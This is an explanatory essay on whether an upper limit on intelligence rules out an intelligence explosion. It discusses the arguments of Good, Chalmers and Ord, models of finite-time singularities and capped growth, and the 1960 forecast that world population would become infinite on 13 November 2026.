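# Does a maximum attainable intelligence make an intelligence explosion impossible?

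## What is an intelligence explosion, and why might an upper limit seem to rule one out?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence to far above human level, driven by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that design better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in print in 1965, and philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued ever since about whether an intelligence explosion could happen, how fast it would go and where it would stop. One objection is that if there is a highest possible level of intelligence, intelligence cannot grow forever and so cannot explode.

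Whether the second half of that sentence follows from the first depends heavily on how we define an explosion. We start with Good's own reasoning.

### Good's argument

Good worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and Turing had similar ideas soon after the war. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, cites a 1951 text in which Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, and traces Good's idea to 1959. The most quoted version is a few sentences in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of that paper is about how the brain stores and recalls meaning, which Good thought people would have to understand better before they could build an ultraintelligent machine.

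In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human being, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and could design better machines still.
5. This would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, in which machines would far surpass people.

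Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Many later quotations omit that condition. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

Step 4 leaves out why a machine that designs better than people should be able to design something better than *itself*. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose that people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than they are. M1 cannot be better than the best machine people are able to design, since people designed it. But M1 is a better designer than people, so the best machine it can design, M2, is better than the best machine they can design. M2 is therefore better than M1.

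Extending the same reasoning to M3 and beyond requires assuming that any machine in the series that is more intelligent than its maker can design something more intelligent than its maker could. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is a somewhat stronger version of this assumption. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and lists several ways it might fail. More intelligent systems might not be better designers, the gains might shrink from one round to the next (say from 10% to 5% to 2.5%), or there might be an upper limit to intelligence.

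If some level of intelligence is the highest possible, a machine at that level cannot design a better one. Good's argument assumes that each machine can design a better successor, which is false for at least that machine. Readers who take Good to be describing an endless series of machines will therefore conclude that a limit refutes him.

### How the explosion came to be a "singularity"

An intelligence explosion is also called a "singularity", a word that was used before Good's paper with a different meaning. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of one of the founders of modern computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Mathematicians use "singularity" for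 a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance because its value grows without bound. Ulam borrowed the term as an image for a break in history, and did not mention intelligent machines or infinite intelligence in that passage.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in a widely read essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In the essay, he noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He quoted Good's paragraph and said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway. Vinge called it a "singularity" because prediction would fail at that point, "where our models must be discarded". Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity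 Is Near* later introduced the word to a much larger public.

In 2010 Chalmers reported that people often called Good's intelligence explosion "the singularity", though they used that name in several senses, some much stricter than others. Good concluded only that human intelligence would be "left far behind", but "singularity" is a mathematical term associated with infinity. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, for example, begins by describing the technological singularity as a scenario in which self-accelerating advances "cause infinite progress in finite time". A reader who treats the two terms as synonyms will wrongly conclude that Good's explosion has to reach infinity too.

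### Self-improvement, human level and the ceiling

Researchers today usually call the process that Good described recursive self-improvement. AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help to produce even better ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly. His usage covers a system that modifies its own files, a system that builds an entirely new successor, and cases where people still do nearly all the work. It also covers cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can occur without an intelligence explosion.

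At least the early part of this process has begun. One of the doubts the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) was that skill at a task is different from skill at getting better at it. His evidence was that the learning methods behind new speech and image recognition systems had not improved themselves, and that people had made every improvement. The distinction still holds, but the evidence is out of date. Ord lists AI systems that have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new AI systems and run experiments to improve existing ones. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. They don't show that the process can run without people, or that it would accelerate if it did.

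The phrase "far above human level" needs defining. Chalmers counts a system as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and as above human level if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls it superintelligent if it is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Walsh fairly complains that writers on the subject are often unclear about whether they mean the average person or the smartest one who ever lived. This ambiguity does little harm if the highest possible intelligence is thousands of times the human level, but it matters much more if the maximum is only slightly above human level.

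Describing growth also requires a number that grows. Following Ord, let A be an AI system's capability score on some chosen measure. If the starting system has A = 1, a system with A = 8 scores eight times as high. There is no agreed way to measure intelligence on such a scale, so some modellers instead use A for how efficiently a system uses its computing power, which is easier to define but not quite the same as intelligence.

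A ceiling is a level that no system can exceed. On a graph of A against time, it is a horizontal line that the curve may approach but never cross. The limit might come from the laws of physics, from the kind of chip or algorithm that developers are using, or from the nature of intelligence itself.

### The argument from a ceiling

The objection now takes three lines:

1. There is a maximum level of intelligence.
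2. An intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow without limit.
3. Therefore there can be no intelligence explosion.

People do make this argument, sometimes nearly as briefly. *Technological Singularity*, a short undated note by Maciej on a Victoria University of Wellington website, describes machines that redesign themselves to be smarter, and so become better at redesigning themselves. Maciej then rejects the idea, saying of an "ever-increasing intelligence" that "it is impossible for it to develop because of an absolute limit on intelligence". The phrase "ever-increasing intelligence" introduces the second premise. Maciej gives no reason for believing in the limit and doesn't say where it lies.

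Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, gives a more careful version of this argument. He favours a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Every agent gets a score between zero and one, and a theoretical agent gets the highest possible score. Hutter observes that "at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible", and gives the example of a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. Some strategies in that world would be perfect, and no player could behave more intelligently than by following one of them. There would be no intelligence explosion, because faster players or more computers could not improve on perfect play.

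Hutter later qualifies this point heavily, but it shows why the argument is appealing. Most abilities that people can define exactly seem to have a best possible performance, and physics adds further limits. Walsh similarly argues that any thinking machine has to obey the laws of nature, such as the speed-of-light limit and the uncertainty principle, so its intelligence may also be limited.

Premise 2 is a problem because "grow without limit" can mean two things. It can mean that for any level of intelligence, however high, some machine eventually passes it. The conclusion then follows at once, since no machine can pass a maximum. The phrase can also mean, more loosely, that intelligence grows from about human level to some large multiple of it within a short time. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold as an illustration. On this reading, the existence of a maximum is not enough to establish the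 conclusion. A maximum at 50 times human level would rule out a hundredfold increase, but a maximum at a million times human level would not.

Writers on both sides of the debate mostly use "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid but finite increase in intelligence. Hutter defines it as rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond human level, and separately defines an "intelligence singularity" as infinite intelligence in finite time. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers again defines the explosion as a rapid increase to far greater than human levels, with no mention of infinity. Muehlhauser (2012), answering an objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, wrote that an explosion would require "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), who doubts that an explosion will happen, also describes a finite increase, in which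 artificial agents quickly become "orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) "more intelligent than their human creators".

In some mathematical models, a quantity does go to infinity by a fixed date. Ord, who studies these models in detail, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He says the usual view is that such a model may fit reality for a while but will stop fitting before that date.

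Premise 1 can also be doubted. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy because it is a tiny, closed world. Hutter points out that the real world is far richer, possibly without limit, and that intelligence may then have no upper limit either, although he does not think this is easy to make rigorous. Physical limits are harder to dismiss, because if current physics is right, there is presumably some bound on what a machine built from a given amount of matter and energy can do.

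But such a limit could be too remote to matter. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think that human thought is anywhere near the limit. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to place humans at or near the limit, but sees equally little reason to think that it must be far above them.

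Some sceptics place the limit close to the human level. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a limit which applies only once AI has used up the resources of the universe would come "a bit too late for us", but predicts that growth will flatten within a factor of ten of the level of human knowledge. The first reason it gives is that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is slowing down. This is a reason to expect slower progress in hardware, but it is not evidence that a mind much more capable than a human one is impossible.

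## Can growth reach infinity in a finite time?

In an equation, growth can reach infinity in a finite time, but exponential growth never does. Suppose an AI system's capability score, A, starts at 1 and doubles every 5 years. It reaches 4 after 10 years and about a million after 100. By any given date, A has doubled only a finite number of times, so it is still finite. This growth follows the equation dA/dt = kA, where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and k is a constant. A system with twice the score improves twice as fast, which is just enough to keep the doubling time constant.

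Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first still takes 5 years, but the next takes 2.5 years, the one after that 1.25 years, and so on. However many of these times we add, the total stays below 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into one decade. If t is the time in decades, then A = 1/(1 − t), and its graph is a hyperbola.

| Time | Exponential growth, doubling every 5 years | Hyperbolic growth, A = 1/(1 − t) |
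|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 years | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 years | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 years | 3.9 | 100 |
| 9.99 years | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 years | 4 | no value |
| 100 years | about 1 million | no value |

The hyperbola passes a million about five minutes before the end of year 10. At year 10, the denominator in the formula is zero. This is a finite-time singularity, meaning that A passes every finite value before a fixed date. The equation here is dA/dt = A², so a system with twice the score improves four times as fast.

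### How strong the feedback has to be

Both examples are cases of dA/dt = kA^p, an equation that many recent models of self-improving AI use in some form. The exponent p measures how strongly the present level of A affects further progress. If p is 0, A has no effect on its own growth and rises in a straight line. If p is ½, A grows roughly as the square of time. If p is 1, A grows exponentially.

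To find out which values of p lead to a singularity, we can work out how long A takes to climb from its starting value, A₀, to some higher value. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^p and integrating gives, for any p other than 1:

t = (A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (k(p − 1))

If p exceeds 1, the term A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A rises. Every level, however high, then comes before the date

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

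and A diverges at t*. If p is less than 1, the same term grows without limit as A rises, and so does the time needed, which means there is no singularity. With A₀ = 1, k = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives t* = 1, the single decade of the example above.

Any p above 1 produces a singularity, but a p only slightly above 1 makes hardly any difference to growth for a long time. With the same k, the singularity is 100 years away if p = 1.1 and 1,000 years away if p = 1.01. After the first 10 years, A has reached 2.87 for p = 1.1, compared with 2.72 for p = 1, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two with confidence.

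Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a standard economic model of research to explain why p would be greater than 1. In this model, two effects slow progress. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the output. New ideas also get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, these effects put p below 1, and progress is slower than exponential.

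Full automation changes this because AI systems then do the research. Let A measure how efficiently the software uses computing power. Doubling A doubles the AI labour that the same chips can supply, and that labour goes into raising A further. The exponent becomes p = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra research labour helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. p exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

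Economists often use the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The ratio r is above 1 exactly when p is above 1.

A measures efficiency here, not intelligence, so Ord suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research into making themselves more intelligent. There is still no model of an actual *intelligence* explosion, which he regards as an important gap.

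### Growth that outruns every exponential and stays finite

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. This cannot happen with the equation dA/dt = kA^p, because the feedback is written as a power of A. Under that equation, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity in a finite time (a singularity).

Replace the power with any function, so that dA/dt = f(A). At height A, the time needed to gain a small extra amount dA is dA/f(A): the distance divided by the speed. Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

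t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, there is a singularity at t*; otherwise A stays finite at every date. The test requires f(A) to stay positive as A rises, because A would stop growing at any level where f(A) fell to zero.

Ord's main example of growth between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate relative to A is log A, which rises forever, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. But the integral is infinite, so A is still finite at any finite time. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially.

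If A starts at 2, and we measure time in decades and use natural logarithms, going from 2 to 4 takes 0.69 decades, from 4 to 8 takes 0.41, and from 8 to 16 takes 0.29. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but so slowly that the total time has no limit. A reaches a million after about 30 years and 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, after about 69 years, and it is still finite after a thousand years.

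A few functions side by side show where the boundary lies:

| Speed of improvement, dA/dt | The nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to | Total time for infinitely many doublings | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (constant) | infinite | no |
| A log A | 1/n | infinite | no |
| A (log A)² | 1/n² | finite | yes |
| A² | 1/2^n | finite | yes |

So a singularity requires the doubling times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, which shrinking to zero does not guarantee.

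Ord suggests one way that AI progress could follow A log A. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log A, then their total contribution is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil, who popularised the word "singularity", preferred this form for the same reason and because it avoids a literal infinity. Ord accepts that the range of such functions is narrow, and that growth would fall back below it if ideas became even modestly harder to find.

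The integral test depends on f(A) all the way up, including at levels no one has observed, so a stretch of data can't establish on its own whether there will be a singularity. Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months. Those figures could be the start of a hyperbola, but they also fit a monthly growth rate that keeps rising by 10 percentage points. In that case A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

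### Improvement in separate rounds

Developers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build its successor. The time this takes is the generation time. In a smooth equation there is no such delay, because every tiny gain in A immediately helps produce the next one.

Suppose each generation takes one year and adds A² to the score A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. It never reaches infinity, because by any date there have been finitely many generations and each has added a finite amount. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with time in years and the same starting value, diverges after one year, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

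A singularity therefore requires generations to get shorter. The best-known argument that they would comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, which Hutter quotes at length. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years, thanks to the work of human researchers. Imagine that AI systems as capable as those researchers take over, and that they run on the computers they are improving. After two years the computers are twice as fast, and so are the AI researchers. Their next doubling takes another two years of work by their own clock, but only one year by ours. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

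2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

Computing speed goes to infinity four years after AI reaches the human level. After each doubling, the speed lies on the hyperbola 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years since AI reached that level.

Hutter credits the idea behind the series to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, whose version was more detailed and used smooth equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years. He expected the halving time to fall to two years once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, which would double the size of the research community.

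Solomonoff's model has two quantities that speed up each other's growth: the size of the research community, c, which counts both people and machines and starts at 1, and the computing power that a dollar buys, x. Spending money at a rate R adds researchers at a rate of R times x, and x grows at a percentage rate proportional to c. Combining the two equations shows that the speed at which c grows depends on c². Under the general rule, an exponent of 2 leads to a singularity.

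The date of the singularity depends on how much people spend. By Solomonoff's calculation, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists. At a tenth of that rate it takes 11.11 years, and at a hundredth 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold thus makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

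Solomonoff did not believe growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations stop being valid near them, and that his result depended on the cost of computing continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. But he thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case.

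Hanson (1996) objected to the halving series at once. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list, he replied to Yudkowsky that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles with every two years of the researchers' own time. Both points are good. Each doubling of chip speed might take more work than the last, and much of the work is building factories and running physical experiments, which do not go faster when the researchers think faster.

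Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) largely agreed that the series was not a forecast, describing it instead as an illustration of explosive growth and positive feedback. He said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AI researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones. He also thought the series left out some reasons to expect faster progress, such as increases in intelligence rather than speed alone.

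Growth can also reach infinity in a finite time if the generation times shrink more slowly than by halving. In work that Ord describes, the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the slowest speed-up that would still produce a singularity. If the nth generation takes 2/n years, the times are 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, and the first million generations take about 29 years. If the nth generation instead takes 2/n² years, all the infinitely many generations together take about 3.3 years.

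### Ord's theorem

Ord turns these cases into a general result. Let the nth generation take a time Tₙ and raise the score by some amount. Then A has a finite-time singularity if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times have a finite sum, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ...
- The total gain in A is without bound, so that for any level some generation passes it.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the total gain is bounded, A stays bounded even after infinitely many generations. A singularity therefore requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the total gain to be unbounded. If both conditions hold, all the generations finish by some fixed date, and A exceeds any given level before then.

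Ord calls the requirement on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many ever shorter stretches. A ceiling on intelligence would violate the other condition.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, but shortening the generations matters far more for a singularity than enlarging the gains. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes a time 1/n and multiplies the score A by 2^A. A soon becomes too large to write down in ordinary notation, but there is no singularity. In another, the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. The gains keep shrinking, yet A goes to infinity by a fixed date.

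Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every generation takes a year and adds A² to the score A, the score rises by a factor of 2 in the first year, 3 in the next, then 7, 43 and 1,807. The doubling time implied by those factors falls from a year to about five weeks and keeps falling towards zero, although every generation still takes a year.

The result does not depend on cutting progress into neat steps, which matters because real improvements overlap and arrive irregularly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied a model in which improvements come at random moments, and come more often as the system gets more capable. A singularity in this model is certain if r exceeds 1 and impossible otherwise, the same threshold as in the smooth equation, although its date varies from one run to the next. The waits between improvements in this model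 can become arbitrarily short.

When Li and colleagues instead required a fixed delay before an improvement could help with research, the singularity disappeared, however short the delay. With r above 1, growth became doubly exponential. Ord gets the same result from a smooth equation with a fixed delay, so the delay rules out the singularity whether or not progress comes in steps.

### A floor on generation time

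Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The feedback loops that could improve AI vary widely in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades, while developing a better way to train models might take months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds, but this improves only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. AI could greatly shorten many of these loops, but each still seems to need some minimum amount of time.

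If each generation is 10% better than the last and takes 10% less time, and the first takes a year of 52 weeks, then all the generation times add up to 520 weeks and A becomes infinite after exactly ten years. A minimum of one week per generation makes no difference for most of that decade. After 38 generations and about 9.8 years, A has reached 37 and the generation time has fallen to about a week, where it stays. From then on, A grows exponentially at 10% a week, doubling about every 7.3 weeks.

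At the ten-year mark, when the version without a floor reaches infinity, A is about 88. A year later it is about 12,500.

The floor therefore removes the singularity, but growth can still be fast. In broad outline, Ord expects progress to be exponential at the pace of human research, then super-exponential while AI shortens the generations, then exponential at a much faster rate until some ceiling takes effect. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

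In smooth equations, growth that is super-exponential but never infinite requires a special function such as A log A. Ord calls such growth "the default" when each generation takes some minimum time. The argument for a minimum is informal, since nobody has measured the shortest possible generation, but it is hard to see how a physical process of designing, building and testing could take no time.

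### Does anything grow faster than exponentially?

This would matter little if super-exponential growth never happened. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that a literal singularity would require machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, and that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" does so over time. He added that even ordinary super-exponential growth does not produce a literal singularity.

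The last point is correct, as A log A shows. But in a comment under Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the claim that such growth hardly ever occurs. He wrote that world economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially over longer periods. Population growth rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, so the doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70.

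Christiano did not expect growth rates to rise forever, and he expected progress to slow even before it reached fundamental limits. He asked whether there is still room for growth to reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity even though nothing becomes infinite.

The long-run record of population growth counts against Felten's general claim. Ord cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the last million years the growth rate of the population, N, had been roughly proportional to its size. This means that dN/dt is proportional to N², which again gives a hyperbola. Kremer attributed this pattern to a feedback between people and technology.

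The record may not be one smooth curve. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. On this account, growth has been exponential within each era, with a jump in speed between eras. Over such a long period, a few large jumps can look much like a hyperbola, but only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. If growth came in jumps, we can infer only that another jump might come.

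### The singularity of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois took the hyperbola literally and calculated when it would reach infinity, publishing the result in *Science*. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, they used 24 estimates of world population covering 2,000 years and put the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That is mid-November 2026, and they gave the day in their paper's title as Friday the 13th.

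Their reasoning began with how people differ from other animals. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains that fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying because of crowding and competition. The three researchers assumed that people, who can communicate and cooperate, solve problems better as their numbers rise, and so multiply faster. Willms writes the model as dN/dt = aN^(1+k) in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The best-fitting k is about 1, so the exponent is close to 2, as in the example of the single decade.

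The fitted curve was very nearly 179 billion people divided by the number of years remaining until late 2026. This gives about 2.7 billion for 1958, close to the actual figure, and more than 60 billion for the start of 2024.

The forecast seemed remarkably accurate for three decades, until the population began to fall behind it in about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), an essay by the historian Alan MacEachern. Willms found the population still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, roughly halfway to the predicted date.

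But the growth pattern behind the curve had ended much earlier. On a hyperbola the growth rate has to keep rising, and the actual rate peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK. Von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science. The total still stayed close to the forecast for another 30 years, because the population had been growing faster than the fitted curve, which rose by only about 1.6% in 1963. By 1993 the curve was rising by about 3% a year, and the real population was growing too slowly to stay close to it.

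Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because famine or a shortage of space imposed a ceiling. They did so as contraception became easier to get, more women had education and paid work, and more families lived in cities. According to SciTechDaily, today's global birth rate is slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the reduction that von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended. More people may still have meant more inventions, but more inventions no longer led to more births, so the feedback loop broke.

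About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

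## Does an upper limit make an intelligence explosion impossible?

An upper limit makes a finite-time singularity impossible, because a singularity requires A to pass every finite value. If no system can score above K on a fixed scale, A never passes K, however strong the feedback or short the generations. Only finitely many people fit on the Earth, and that alone meant von Foerster's population hyperbola could not continue to its end date.

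An intelligence explosion only has to be a fast rise to a level far above human intelligence. To refute the claim that a ceiling makes this impossible, we need only one consistent example of growth that has a ceiling but still climbs very high very quickly, and the example doesn't have to be a forecast.

West Texas A&M University's *Science Questions with Surprising Answers* (2013) points out that every growth pattern eventually meets some fundamental limit. Its example is a bridge that sways more and more, which will break long before the swaying reaches the moon. The limit in this example keeps the swaying finite but doesn't stop it from destroying the bridge.

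### A hyperbola with a ceiling

For a worked example, take the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = A² and multiply the speed by a factor that falls to zero at the ceiling:

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K)

While A is far below K, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the ceiling barely slows growth. With K = 1,000,000, a system at A = 1,000 improves at 99.9% of the uncapped speed. As A approaches K, the factor and the growth rate both approach zero.

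To find how long A takes to climb from 1 to a given level, we again divide each small gain by the speed at that height and add up the times. The result is

t = (1 − 1/A) + (1/K) ln[A(K − 1)/(K − A)]

The first part, 1 − 1/A, is the time the uncapped hyperbola takes to reach the same level. The second part is the delay the ceiling causes. For K = 1,000,000 and A = 900,000, the logarithm is about 16, so the delay is about 16 millionths of a time unit. A reaches 90% of the ceiling at t = 1.000015, while the uncapped hyperbola diverges at t = 1. If the unit is a decade, the difference is about 80 minutes.

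With K = 2, by contrast, the same equation gives A = 1.8, or 90% of the ceiling, at about t = 1.54. A has still not doubled after more than 15 years, and it never will.

| Ceiling, K | 90% of the ceiling | Time to reach 90% | Time to reach A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 15.4 years | never |
| 10 | 9 | 13.3 years | never |
| 100 | 90 | 10.6 years | never |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10.1 years | 9.95 years |
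| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 10.0 years | 9.90 years |
| none | no value | no value | 9.90 years |

Every row except the last has a ceiling. If an explosion means a hundredfold rise within a decade or so, it happens in two of those five cases. Whether a ceiling prevents an explosion therefore depends on how high it is.

The same contrast appears in A's relative growth rate, A(1 − A/K), which rises until A is half of K and then falls. With K = 1,000,000, this rate rises for almost 19 doublings. With K = 2, A starts at half the ceiling, so the rate falls from the first day.

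A high ceiling is compatible even with a fairly demanding definition. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the capped model, the absolute speed of improvement increases until A is two-thirds of K.

In the last stretch of the steepest curve (K = 1,000,000), A climbs from 1,000 to 900,000 in under four days. That speed shouldn't be taken literally, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If each 10% improvement took a week, the same climb would take about 71 weeks, and a 900-fold rise in 16 months is still an explosion by any ordinary standard.

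A more serious limitation of this equation is that its ceiling has little effect until A gets close to it, whereas real progress might become much harder long before that. A high ceiling allows an explosion, but something still has to drive the growth.

Opponents can make their argument valid by claiming that the maximum is lower than the level an explosion requires. They then need evidence of how high the maximum is, because claiming that a maximum exists does not show this.

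### S-curves

Modis (2011) argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every exponential curve describing a real growth process is part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. He estimates that growth begins to look explosive no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling.

Even if this is right about every growth process, we can't infer from it how high the curve goes. A process at 13% of its ceiling may already have grown a good deal and can still grow more than sevenfold. The capped hyperbola with K = 1,000,000 is itself S-shaped. We also can't infer the ceiling from the early part of the curve. At A = 10,000, the speed of improvement with a ceiling of a million is only 1% lower than with a ceiling of a billion.

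*The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student project, relies on Modis's work to argue that AI will never reach a "runaway" point. It gives world population as an example of explosive growth followed by a dramatic slowdown. This example doesn't help the argument much, because the explosive growth still happened before the slowdown. The population also roughly tripled between 1958 and 2026, although it fell far short of the hyperbola.

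### How many steps does an explosion need?

A ceiling does pose a problem for one precise version of the argument for an explosion, Chalmers's. In his version, AI₁ is the first system more intelligent than any human, AI₀ is its maker, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system is at least δ more intelligent than the system that made it.

Chalmers's crucial premise is that for every n, if AIₙ exists, AIₙ₊₁ will exist too, unless a "defeater" such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it. He bases this on his proportionality thesis that if AI₂ is better than AI₁ by some margin, the best system AI₂ can design is better than the best system AI₁ can design by a similar margin, and so on up the series.

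If intelligence has a maximum, this premise is false as first stated, because a series that never ends and gains at least δ at every step eventually passes any given level, including the maximum. Chalmers concedes that one might reasonably doubt whether the thesis holds "all the way to infinity".

Chalmers repairs the argument by restricting its premise to the first k steps, say 100, where k increases of δ are enough to reach superintelligence. This is sufficient because the argument concludes only that there will be superintelligence, so the series can stop there. He also suggests restricting the premise to a particular class of systems. That helps if some kinds of machine are poor designers, but it doesn't solve the problem of a ceiling unless the number of steps is limited too.

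We can treat δ as a ratio and, following one of Chalmers's illustrations, assume that superintelligence requires a hundredfold rise in intelligence. Reaching it then takes 49 steps if each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, or seven if each is twice as intelligent. With 100 steps, gains of about 4.7% each are enough.

If each step in the series is a 10% gain, a ceiling at a million times the starting level leaves room for 144 steps, nearly three times the 49 required to reach superintelligence. A ceiling at 50 times the starting level leaves room for only 41 steps, and a ceiling at twice the starting level for only seven, so in both cases the series ends before superintelligence. The repaired argument, like the capped hyperbola, therefore works only if the ceiling is far enough above the starting level.

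More steps may be necessary if the ability that improves itself is not the one people care about. Chalmers gives the example of programming ability, which might improve itself and also improve certain reasoning abilities. If a hundredfold gain in reasoning requires a thousandfold gain in programming, the process needs 73 of the 10% steps, and the ceiling on programming ability has to be at least a thousand times the starting level.

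The same reasoning applies to limits on speed. Chalmers adapts Yudkowsky's series of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... years by making each generation 10% more intelligent than the last as well as twice as fast. He notes that physics presumably prevents the series from continuing forever. If no machine can run more than 64 times as fast as the first, the machines reach that speed after six generations, and each later generation takes about 11 days. The hundredfold rise in intelligence then takes about 5.3 years, compared with just under four without the limit.

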